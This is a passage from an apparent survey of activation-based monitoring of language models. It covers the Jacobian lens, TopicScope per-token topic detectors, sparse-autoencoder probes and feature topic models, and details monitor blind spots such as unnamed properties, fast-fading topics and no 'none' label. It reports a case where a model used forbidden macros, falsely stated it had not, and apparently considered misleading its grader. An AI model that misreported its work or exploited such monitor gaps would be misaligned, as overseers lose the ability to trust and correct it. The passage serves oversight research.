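Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that the lens can express, and argue that it serves as a workspace that many parts of the network share. A model's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so the lens vectors together can reproduce practically any activation. A vector therefore counts as inside the workspace only if it is a sum of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

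To find out whether the workspace matters for report, they needed a representation of each concept that did not come from the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a part inside the workspace, built from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The part inside the workspace accounted for only 6–7% of the variance.

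The model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, the researchers swapped the item for another from the same category, such as soccer for rugby. They counted the swap as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. All the changes had the same magnitude.

| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
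| Part of the concept inside the workspace | 59% |
| Part of the concept outside the workspace | 5% |

When they also held the relevant lens readings at their original values, so that the concept could not re-enter the workspace in later layers, the 5% fell to zero. Most of what the model encoded about a concept therefore had almost no influence on what it reported. A linear probe doesn't separate the variance that influences reports from the rest. It could reach high accuracy using the other 93% of the variance alone, and that accuracy would then be good evidence that the model encodes the concept but poor evidence that the model can report it.

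The argument here is partly circular. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, that the lens is by construction a measure of reportability, averaged or "smeared" over contexts, so many of the properties found in the workspace follow from how the researchers looked for it. The objection is strong against the sport experiment, because lens vectors are the directions that make the model more likely to say a word, so it is not very surprising that swapping them changes which word it says.

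This objection has less force against the experiments on reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". The definition of a lens vector guarantees some connection between the spider vector and the word "spider", but not that later layers will retrieve the leg count of whichever animal is represented there. With swaps of this kind, the predicted answer ranked first in 70% of 50 two-step factual prompts on Sonnet 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

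The spider vector might already have contained some "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers themselves, and found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. They also repeated the split into inside and outside parts on 90 two-step prompts. The inside part redirected the answer in 61% of cases. The outside part did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the workspace. These figures suggest that the lens can read most of what the model uses, at least for short chains of factual reasoning.

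### Properties the model uses without naming

The most serious limit on topic reading is that the lens can fail to show information the model clearly uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passage with two different questions. One asked for the next word, which the model could get right only if it was sensitive to some property of the text, such as its tense. The other asked it to name the property. With a passage set in the past, the word "past" never appeared among the lens's top ten tokens when the model only had to continue the text, but it did appear when the question was about when the events took place. Similarly, "adjective" was missing when the model correctly supplied an adjective, but appeared at three positions when the question was about the part of speech.

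An experiment on line length gave a similar result and allowed a stronger test. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its lines at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters each line has. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions and the model answered "46". The same swap changed that answer to "65".

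A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. With passages in Spanish, "Spanish" showed up about as often whatever the model had to do. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the question was what language the passage was in, and also when the model had to name a famous author in that language (Gabriel García Márquez became Victor Hugo). But a model that had to continue the passage went on writing fluent Spanish. The cases combine as follows:

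| Task | Property the task depends on | In the lens? | Does a swap change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Language | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author in it | Language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Language | Yes | No |
| State the line length | Line length | Yes | Yes |
| Break lines at the right width | Line length | No | No |

An overseer can't conclude that a model isn't using a property just because the word for it is absent from the lens, or that the current step depends on the property just because the word is present. Asking the model about the property doesn't solve this, because the question changes which words appear in the lens. In Dehaene and Naccache's interpretation, routine information stays out of the workspace until a task requires the model to report or manipulate it.

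Some evidence suggests that a topic such as chemistry is less likely to stay hidden than tense or line length. Gurnee and colleagues decomposed activations into features with a different method and found that the features outside the workspace were mostly low-level ones related to syntax and bookkeeping. But they warn that behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might become automatic and bypass the workspace. For example, an agent that has processed millions of invoices may do some of its accounting this way.

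### What survives when the workspace is suppressed

To see which tasks depend on the workspace, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would disrupt internal reasoning rather than the choice of the next word. They tested fourteen tasks at three strengths of removal, which differed in how many layers they covered.

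Even at the greatest strength, the suppression barely affected the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a test covering dozens of academic subjects), pick the odd one out, copy an answer out of a passage, classify sentiment and judge whether a sentence was grammatical. Its performance on two-step factual reasoning fell to nearly zero. It also did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions that weren't multiple-choice. Its performance on school-level mathematics problems suffered much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps partly replaced the suppressed ones.

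The MMLU result matters for monitoring domains because the test includes subjects such as chemistry and law. A model that still answers chemistry questions correctly is using its knowledge of chemistry in some form, apparently without needing the strongest contents of the workspace. However, the ablation removed only part of the J-space, although Anthropic's summary describes deleting it entirely. A typical position in these layers has about 25 active lens vectors and the ablation removed ten, so the remaining vectors may have been enough to answer the questions.

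The results on ordinary documents are more encouraging. At most positions, suppressing the workspace changed the model's predictions far less than it did in two-step reasoning. But the disrupted predictions that Gurnee and colleagues present depended on something the model had inferred about the surrounding text, such as the topic of a clinical paper, the historical setting of a speech or the nationality of a botanist. Without the lens vectors, the model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were generic. In these passages, at least, the model was using an unstated subject through representations that the lens can read.

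### Topics as groups of words

The lens outputs single tokens, and a topic often appears as a cluster of them. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and read the lens at each comma. After only "shark", the lens already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". If all the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared in the lens within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. If the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared at any one comma, and that number did not grow as the list went on.

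Dehaene and Naccache conclude that the workspace holds only a few coherent ideas at once, and that its 25 or so active words are best understood as aspects of one "state of mind" or context. This suits a monitor with broad labels better than one with narrow labels, because many related words point to the same subject. If "whale" appears in the readout of a text about sharks, it is evidence that the topic is marine life, not whales. Similarly, a word for a dangerous compound might appear while the model is dealing with a harmless related compound.

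Subjects also disappeared quickly in the lists. When eight animals were followed by colours, colour words took over the readout after a single colour, and most of the animals were gone. In lists made of 20-word blocks, each category disappeared within a few words of the start of the next. So a monitor that reads the lens only at the end of a reply could miss a subject that occupied the middle of it, such as the 50 tokens about a supplier's password in the earlier example. Within one subject, though, the contents of the readout tend to persist from token to token. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested the method on several open models and found it better than other linear methods at picking out features that change slowly over a text and affect the output, as topics usually do.

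Many topics do not have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, appears in the lens as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to realise that they belong together. "Nerve agent" would probably be split in the same way, and "agent" has many innocent uses. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* is one attempt to extend the method to such phrases. Like the topic models of the previous section, the list also does not show how concepts relate to one another.

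### How far the results carry over to other models

Nearly all of these experiments used Anthropic's models. Nanda and two collaborators repeated some of them on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, with mixed results. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on verbal report, and the experiments on holding a concept in mind were moderately successful. Tests worked when the intermediate concept was in another language or was the correct form of a misspelt word. In two-step factual recall, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, possibly because the questions were too easy. The tests on planned rhymes and arithmetic failed, and Nanda thought the cause might be experimenter error or a less capable model. Overall, he thought the lens is useful for generating hypotheses about what a model is doing, but will miss important things and produce many false positives.

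The lens's output also varies by layer. In Sonnet 4.5, it is mostly noise in the first third of the network and mostly predicts the next token in the last few layers. The interesting content lies in between. Hoel points out that Gurnee and colleagues drew the upper boundary somewhat after the fact, as they acknowledge, and that an early outside analysis found no sharp division into three parts in open models. He also stresses their remark that the logit lens captures much of the same structure. Nanda's group also saw a blurrier pattern in Qwen, with two or three overlapping bands where Sonnet 4.5 had one.

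Hoel sees these as problems for the claim that language models have a workspace like the one some theories of consciousness describe. They matter less for reading topics. A monitor that correctly reports "chemistry" is useful whether or not the layers it reads form a distinct block, and if the logit lens finds many of the same words, that is some reason to think they are not an artefact of the averaging. But the best layers to read may differ between models, so an overseer would have to test the lens on each model, using texts whose subjects are known, before relying on it.

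## Recognising topics from a fixed list

The J-lens can return any word in a model's vocabulary, so someone has to decide what "whale" or "agent" indicates. An overseer who already knows which subjects matter can instead train a classifier that assigns a label from a fixed list. If the classifier runs on the activations at every token, its label can change in the middle of a reply.

Most systems that check whether an assistant is staying on topic classify a prompt, a turn or a finished reply as a whole. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) describes TopicScope, which labels each token while the model is still writing. It is designed for single-purpose assistants, such as a telecom company's billing assistant that should discuss invoices, payments and refunds but not give tax or legal advice. Its main detectors use the output of a sparse autoencoder rather than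 the activations directly.

### Sparse autoencoders

An activation mixes many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that rewrites it as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If the dictionary has m features, the encoder turns an activation h into a list of m feature strengths:

f(h) = JumpReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature, and b_enc is a list of fixed offsets. JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature and otherwise replaces it with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

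ĥ = W_dec · f(h) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes. Training pushes ĥ towards h and penalises the number of active features, so only a small fraction of the dictionary is active at any token. Training doesn't specify what the SAE's features should mean, but many of them each respond to one recognisable concept.

The procedure can lose weak signals of a topic. Suppose an activation is h = (3, 1), where the first direction stands for invoices and the second for tax. Three features have encoder rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), with no offsets and a threshold of 1.5 each. The encoder computes (3, 1, −3), and JumpReLU reduces this to (3, 0, 0). If the first feature's decoder column is (1, 0), the rebuilt activation is (3, 0). The original activation contained a weak tax signal, but a classifier that receives only the features can't detect it.

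### Training on finished text

A language model reads a prompt in one pass, called prefill, but writes one token at a time. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at token 200 depends only on tokens 1 to 200, whether the model read them or wrote them. Mallagundla and Patel could therefore train their detectors on finished conversations, in which every token already had a label, and run the same detectors during generation. The detectors also had to label each token without using later ones, which do not exist yet when a live monitor labels the token.

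The text still differs between the two settings. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the training conversations, while the monitored models were the 1-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. A detector could learn patterns specific to one model's writing and do badly on another's.

The dataset contains 10,000 conversations, each with a short prompt and a reply of 675 words on average. The seven topics are enterprise documents, general news and content, customer service, legal, financial, HR and people operations, and healthcare. About four in five conversations cover two to four of them, and the generator marked where each topic began and ended. Mallagundla and Patel also varied the transitions so that a detector could not rely on phrases such as "On a separate note". In a quarter of the multi-topic conversations, the reply changes topic without any such phrase. The researchers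 used 7,000 conversations for training and kept 1,500 for the final test.

They took activations from the last ten layers of each Gemma model and passed them through SAEs that Google had already published, with 16,384 features per layer. To keep the detectors small, they used only 150 features per layer, chosen in one of four ways:

- Summation keeps the features with the largest total activation over the training text. It ignores the topic labels.
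- The F-statistic keeps the features whose average activation differs most between topics, relative to how much it varies within a topic.
- Group lasso trains a linear probe on all the features with a penalty that pushes most of them out, and keeps the survivors.
- Dynamic selection keeps the 150 strongest features at each token, so the set changes from token to token.

A fifth version skipped the SAE and gave the detectors the raw activations.

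Mallagundla and Patel trained three kinds of detector on each input. The recurrent detector (a GRU) keeps a fixed-size summary of everything so far and updates it at each token. The convolutional detector (based on a design called ConvNeXt) uses the most recent 379 tokens. The third is a small transformer that can use any earlier token.

### Accuracy on written and generated text

The main score is macro-F1. For each topic, precision is the share of tokens given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of tokens deserving the label that receive it. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average over the seven topics. On the test conversations, the scores in per cent were:

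| Input | 1B recurrent | 1B convolutional | 1B transformer | 4B recurrent | 4B convolutional | 4B transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 94.5 | 96.2 | 94.3 | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| F-statistic | 96.4 | 96.2 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Group lasso | 96.8 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| Dynamic | 96.1 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 |
| Raw activations | 96.5 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 |

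Nearly every combination exceeds 90%, so the topic of a token is easy to extract from these activations, at least when there are seven broad topics and the test text comes from the same writer as the training text. Summation does worst on the larger model, where its recurrent detector also depended heavily on one layer. Zeroing that layer's features cut the overlap between predicted and true labels by 32.5 percentage points. With the F-statistic, zeroing any one layer cut the same detector's overlap by at most 1.2 points. The F-statistic also takes little compute because it needs only one pass over the labelled text.

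On the 4B model, the detectors performed worst on enterprise documents and HR. Mallagundla and Patel point out that a memo about staffing policy and an HR plan are much alike, so some of these errors may come from the list of topics more than from the detectors.

To test the detectors during generation, the researchers had Gemma answer 1,000 of the test prompts and ran the detectors on its replies without retraining them. Nobody had labelled these replies, so the researchers compared the detectors' labels with the topics requested in each prompt. With label-based or dynamic feature selection, the detectors assigned 90–98% of the generated tokens to a requested topic. Random guessing among the seven topics would score about 38%, because the average conversation in the dataset covers 2.65 of them. With summation on the 4B model, the recurrent detector scored only 69%.

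These figures show that the labels stay sensible when the writer changes. They are weak evidence of how well a detector would catch a real digression, because the score is based on agreement with the request. If Gemma had digressed into healthcare and the detector had correctly labelled the digression, the detector's score would have fallen.

Coverage was weaker. Mallagundla and Patel counted a reply as fully covering the requested topics if each topic received at least a tenth of the reply's tokens. With the same label-based and dynamic inputs, between 63% and 84% of replies met this threshold. The rate was close to 100% for prompts about one topic, but only 34% to 62% for prompts about four.

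Mallagundla and Patel attribute most of the gap to Gemma, which seems to skip some of the topics when a prompt asks about several. They also ran the summation detectors on GPT-5.6 Luna's replies to the same prompts. Those replies address every topic, and the detectors found full coverage in 95–99% of them. Raising the limit on reply length made no difference, since Gemma usually stopped well before reaching it. Their explanation is plausible, but the threshold may account for part of the gap. At Gemma's average reply length of about 1,240 tokens, an adequate 100-token answer would fall below the threshold and count as missing. Distinguishing skipped topics from short answers and detector errors would require labels for Gemma's own text. Those labels would also show whether the detectors place a change of topic at the right token during generation, which has not been tested.

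### Inserted, removed and reordered passages

A detector could do well in these tests by copying the list of topics from the prompt and reporting them in order. It would be useless for detecting drift, since it would report whatever the user had asked for. Mallagundla and Patel checked for this by editing replies from the test set and running them through Gemma again.

The detectors seem to label tokens mostly by content. One test deleted a requested topic from the reply but left it in the prompt. On average, the detectors assigned the missing topic to only 1–4% of the remaining tokens, or 7–8% when the missing topic was enterprise documents. Another test rearranged the passages so that none followed the order of the prompt. With dynamic features, the transformer lost up to 5 points of macro-F1, probably because it can look back at the whole prompt and every training reply had answered the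 questions in order. The convolutional detector, whose short window usually leaves the prompt out, lost no more than 1.1 points in any of the tests. Scores did not change in a control test that swapped a passage for one on the same topic from another conversation.

Inserting short jokes and small talk between topics lowered accuracy on the genuine text around them by at most 3.6 points across the inputs tested, but the loss was concentrated in one label, general news. For a recurrent detector on the 1B model, precision on that label fell from 84% to 61%, while precision on the other topics changed by a point or two. General news was the closest match on the list for the jokes, and the detector also applied it to neighbouring text.

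### The missing "none" label

TopicScope has no label for text outside its seven topics, so it had to assign the jokes to those topics. This gap matters more to an overseer than a few points of accuracy, because unsanctioned work may well concern a subject that is not on the list.

The billing assistant shows how the problem arises. Tax is the very subject it is supposed to avoid, and tax is not among the seven topics. Suppose it writes, "Your refund will appear on the May invoice. You could also deduct the phone as a business expense." A detector with TopicScope's list might produce probabilities like these, which are invented for illustration:

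| Token | Customer service | Financial | Legal | Other four topics | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Customer service |
| invoice | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.04 | Customer service |
| also | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Customer service |
| deduct | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.05 | Financial |
| business | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.11 | Financial |
| expense | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.10 | Financial |

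The label changes at "deduct", as it should, but whether this raises an alarm depends on which labels the overseer has permitted. A billing assistant needs to talk about payments, so its overseer would probably permit "financial" as well as "customer service", and the drift into tax would raise no alarm. Permitting only "customer service" would catch the drift, but would also raise an alarm whenever a customer asked about paying in instalments. Better training would not help, because "financial" is the best label available for tax.

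The arithmetic of the final step makes things worse. A classifier of this kind computes a score s for each topic and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax:

p(topic k) = e^(s(k)) / (e^(s(1)) + … + e^(s(7)))

Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. At "expense", the scores might be 1 for financial, 0.5 for legal, −1 for customer service and −2 for each of the rest. If every score were two points lower, there would be far less evidence for every topic, but the row in the table would be identical. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so they can't show that none of the topics fits.

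A detector could still alert an overseer to text from outside the list by being less confident about it. Mallagundla and Patel measured how often a genuine token received higher confidence than an inserted one, where 50% is chance. The recurrent and transformer detectors mostly scored between 80% and 91%. The convolutional detector with dynamic features scored 54% on the 1B model and 51% on the 4B model, so its confidence barely distinguished genuine tokens from inserted ones. Yet it had the highest macro-F1 of the SAE-based detectors on both models, so choosing among them by that measure would have selected the one least able to flag text from outside the list. The test was also fairly easy, because jokes and small talk resemble legitimate billing talk much less than tax advice does.

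One remedy is to score each topic separately with σ(s), the function used in linear probes. With the lower set of scores, financial gets 0.27, legal 0.18 and everything else 0.05 or less. All of these are below 0.5, so the monitor can report that no listed topic applies. With the higher set, financial and legal both pass 0.5, so the monitor can report both topics. Several monitors for harmful content already work similarly. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a classifier that gives every token eight scores, seven for kinds of risk and one for "safe". A token can have several risks at once, but a penalty in training discourages high scores for both "safe" and a risk. The method in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) likewise estimates a separate score for each category of harm from a single activation.

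The other obvious remedy is to train a "none" label on examples. Mallagundla and Patel suggest an off-topic class as a next step. Suitable examples are hard to supply because "none" has to cover every subject that is not on the list. A detector trained to put poetry and football under "none" may still put tax under "financial", and separate scores could fail in the same way, since unfamiliar text won't necessarily score low. Ant Group's training data is a partial solution, pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones that share their vocabulary but differ in intent. The billing assistant's designers could similarly pair questions about charges on a bill with questions about claiming those charges against tax, but this works only for neighbouring subjects they think of. Another approach, covered in a later section, avoids the need for off-topic examples by training only on permitted conversations.

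### Whether sparse autoencoders help

In TopicScope, the SAE made little difference to accuracy. Raw activations gave the best score in two of the six combinations of model and detector, and came within 0.6 points of the best in the others. Detectors using raw activations also transferred to generated text about as well as those using the SAE.

The SAE did make the detectors smaller. With a fixed selection of SAE features, a detector has 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters on either Gemma model. With raw activations, it has 4.0 to 9.8 million on the 1B model and 7.6 to 20.7 million on the 4B model, because the larger model has longer activations. Mallagundla and Patel conclude that SAE features keep the detector's size constant as the monitored model grows.

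That is true of the detector but not quite of the whole monitor, which also needs the matching rows of the SAE's encoder to compute its 1,500 features. These rows add 1.7 million parameters on the 1B model and 3.8 million on the 4B model, and they get longer as the model's activations do. With them included, the recurrent detector on the 4B model needs 5.9 million parameters instead of 20.7 million. The saving is smaller for the convolutional detector, which needs 7.4 million instead of 9.7 million. Even the largest of these is only about half a per cent of the size of the model it monitors. The study did not try simpler ways of shrinking the raw input, such as using fewer layers, so the saving may not require an SAE. A clearer advantage of the SAE is that each input is a feature someone can look up, which helps in finding out why a detector assigned a label.

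Earlier work had cast doubt on SAE features as inputs for classifiers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained probes mainly on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and ran it on the test data. Adding SAE probes to the methods they could pick from slightly lowered the average result when data was plentiful and balanced, and brought no consistent gain when examples were few or classes were unbalanced. When they compared the methods directly, using mislabelled data or a change in the type of text, SAE probes did no better overall and often did worse.

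A feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English texts (0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance) dropped to 0.64 when the texts were in French. The feature represented an English phrase, although its label suggested a concept. A topic monitor built on such features could stop detecting a topic when the conversation changed language.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs looked better when compared with weak baselines. When SAE probes could use all the tokens of a text and ordinary probes only the last one, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of the tasks. The figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way of combining tokens. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline.

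In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for detecting harmful intent in prompts. They trained probes on some jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) and tested them on others. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on the new jailbreaks. Probes on single SAE features failed to fit even the training data, and probes on about twenty features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the rebuilt activation ĥ than on the original h, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information, as in the toy case above. The team found SAEs useful for spotting flaws in its data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, but gave SAE research a lower priority.

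In an exchange about these results, Sam Marks argued that they are weak evidence against SAEs in general. Even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into understandable parts might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because classifying well from a few concepts is a different goal. The objection seems right, and it matters for anyone who wants SAEs to reveal unexpected content. But it does not justify using SAEs as inputs for a monitor with a fixed list of topics, because that monitor only has to classify.

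The main evidence in favour of probes on SAE features comes from a commercial system. In October 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire described in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* how it had helped the Japanese firm Rakuten find personal data in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. A classifier labelled each token as a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. To protect privacy, Goodfire trained it only on synthetic messages, but it had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. Probes on SAE features generalised to the real messages much better than probes on raw activations, and Rakuten put the SAE probes into use.

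Goodfire was surprised by the result and offered several possible reasons. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies, the SAE had a smaller dictionary relative to its model's size, and the task required a label for each token instead of one for the whole prompt. Japanese may also have mattered, since SAE probes had no advantage on English-only data. The comparison favours SAEs only over other kinds of probe, because a small text classifier that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes on one measure and beat them on another. The activations came from a separate 8-billion-parameter model that read the messages alongside Rakuten's agent, so the deployment shows that SAE features can be good inputs for a classifier, but it did not involve monitoring the agent itself.

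TopicScope used no messages from real users, so it could not have shown the kind of advantage that Goodfire found. Its closest equivalent was the change from GPT-5.6 Luna's text to Gemma's, where raw activations still worked well. Raw activations are therefore a reasonable default for a fixed list of topics. An SAE is worth trying when the training data differs greatly from the text the monitor will be used on, or when someone needs to inspect what a label was based on.

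### Other models and other lists

Other research suggests that broad domains leave clear traces in activations. In *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge*, Hipolito Garcia, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters questions on mathematics, biomedicine, law and the humanities. Before the models wrote anything, the researchers measured the spread of the numbers in the last token's activation at each layer. This reduces each layer's activation to one number, but the resulting curves still grouped by domain, even after fine-tuning. Some of the grouping may reflect the form of the questions, since a school mathematics problem and a summary of a court case differ in more than subject. The researchers varied the sources and styles of the questions to limit this effect. An early look at one model also showed mathematics and biomedicine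 lying close together.

*Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) identifies a single position in the activation that behaves like a domain classifier for both mathematics and biology questions. The position responds most strongly to words that name or clearly signal the subject, including "mathematics" and "biology". A monitor that relied on such a signal could also give a misleading domain reading. For example, it might report biology because an invoice was addressed to a biology department.

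The Gemma models in TopicScope and the four models in the domain study are very small by current standards. Monitors of this type also run on much larger models, but they detect harm rather than ordinary subject matter. Ant Group has adapted SingProbe to 29 open models. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) attached a recurrent classifier with about 350,000 parameters to a model with 501 billion. It scores every token for one domain, the misuse of cybersecurity skills. Running on an extra graphics processor, the classifier slowed the model's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Model size is therefore unlikely to prevent topic labelling, although nobody in these studies has tried it on a large model with a list as varied as TopicScope's.

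The training data may be a bigger problem. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled passages, and their detector was still improving when the data ran out. They also found real deployment data harder than the synthetic conversations they had generated, a reason to expect TopicScope's scores to fall in practice. Length is another risk. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and they had to design new ways of combining the tokens before such probes were fit for use in Google's products. TopicScope's conversations each have one question and one answer, but the slow drift that worried its designers happens over many turns.

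## Finding topics that nobody listed in advance

A fixed list of topics can cover obvious dangers, such as explosives or stolen passwords, and subjects close to the assigned work, such as tax for a billing assistant. Other departures from the task are hard to anticipate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a programming task in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. Readings of its activations suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead a grader. Few designers would put "the grader" on a list of topics for a coding assistant, so a detector with an ordinary list would probably have labelled the whole episode "software".

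Without a list of topics, software has to find the important patterns in the activations, and a person or program has to describe what they mean. The J-lens describes them only in single tokens. Two other kinds of methods give fuller descriptions. Feature dictionaries learn recurring patterns from data, and researchers then name the patterns and group them into themes. Activation verbalisers are language models that describe an activation in sentences.

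### Naming features

Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unnamed features. To name one, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the feature most strongly, and ask a language model what they have in common. If these passages are about aphids, crop spraying and fungicide doses, the name might be "pesticides".

A name chosen this way can be wrong. The feature may respond to farm supplies in general and only most strongly to pesticides, or the passages may share a theme that is common across the whole collection and has little to do with the feature. Joh and Yu (2026), in *Beyond Top Words*, therefore tested the names they gave to features. They showed one language model ten documents that activated the feature strongly, ten that activated it moderately and ten that did not activate it, and asked for a short name. A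 second model then received only the name and 60 documents, half of which activated the feature, and had to predict whether each one did.

They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall, and accepted names that scored at least 0.8. Suppose the name is "pesticides" and the second model picks 30 of the 60 documents, including 24 of the 30 correct ones. Precision and recall are both 24/30, or 0.8, so the name just passes. The threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because a model that picked all 60 documents would score 0.67 without using the name.

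Many features still lack an acceptable name. Joh and Yu trained dictionaries of 2,048 features on a collection of online newsgroup posts. When each document could activate at most 8 features, 35% of the dictionary had an acceptable name, but the share fell to 14% when the limit was 32. An overseer who looks up an active feature may therefore find no usable name, or one that predicts the feature's behaviour poorly.

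### Grouping features into themes

Individual features are also too fine-grained for someone who wants to know what an agent worked on today. Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, grouped them with LDA, the topic-modelling method described earlier, using features in place of words. They ran each document through the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and counted the tokens at which each feature was unusually strong (above the 80th percentile of its non-zero values). A supplier's letter might have counts of 14 for "pesticides" and 9 for "payment deadlines". LDA then identified groups of features that tended to occur in the same documents. To describe a group, the researchers listed the names of its most heavily weighted features or had a language model summarise them in a sentence.

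Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that the resemblance to topic modelling goes deeper. They start from a document embedding, a single vector that a model computes for a whole document, and assume that it is a sum of topic directions plus noise. If D is the embedding, w(k) the direction for topic k and a(k) ≥ 0 the strength of that topic, the most probable strengths are the ones that minimise

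‖D − Σ a(k) · w(k)‖² / (2σ²) + λ · Σ a(k)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and λ sets the penalty on total strength. One standard type of sparse autoencoder minimises the same expression during training. The first term is its reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Dividing the strengths by their sum gives a topic mixture, so strengths of 3, 1 and 0 mean 75% of one topic, 25% of another and none of the third.

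The derivation needs some strong assumptions, such as that a document's embedding is the sum of very many small contributions and that each topic always points in exactly the same direction. It shows that an SAE is a reasonable tool for finding topics, but not that every feature is a topic. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that embeddings also contain sentiment, style and document length, and that a feature's strength does not always match the topic's importance. To get broader themes, they learned which words went with each feature and clustered features with similar words. This lets them change the number of themes without retraining the SAE.

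In the evaluations, topic models built on features mostly did better than those built on words. Girrbach and Akata gave a language model five words from one theme and a sixth from another, and asked it to find the intruder. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. With 50 themes, averaged over five text collections, the language model found the intruder 54% of the time when the themes came from features, and 45% when they came from the best of eight other topic models. With 500 themes, the figures were 40% and 32%.

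Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which of two sets of topics better captured a document. One of their models ranked first in 14 of 16 cases, which covered eight document collections and two ways of presenting the topics. Its advantage over the word-based version of the same method was largest for short or abstract texts (emotional Reddit comments, poems and stories), where it corresponded to winning about three in four comparisons. Rankings by 68 people on two of the collections agreed well with GPT-4.1's.

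The features also revealed themes that word counts had missed. More than 70% of the feature-based themes closely matched a word-based one for summaries of congressional bills, but almost none did for the Reddit comments and poems. In Phillis Wheatley's poem "On Being Brought from Africa to America", LDA on words found a religious theme and some generic poetic ones, while LDA on features also found themes of race and history. A monitor that only looked for telltale words could miss such themes.

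Joh and Yu compared the themes with labels that people had given to the documents. They set the number of themes to match the number of labels. An overseer looking for unexpected topics would not know that number. The scores below are micro-F1, which pools all documents, so common labels count for more.

| Collection | LDA on words | Best other topic model | LDA on SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
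| Newsgroup posts | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Reuters news stories | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

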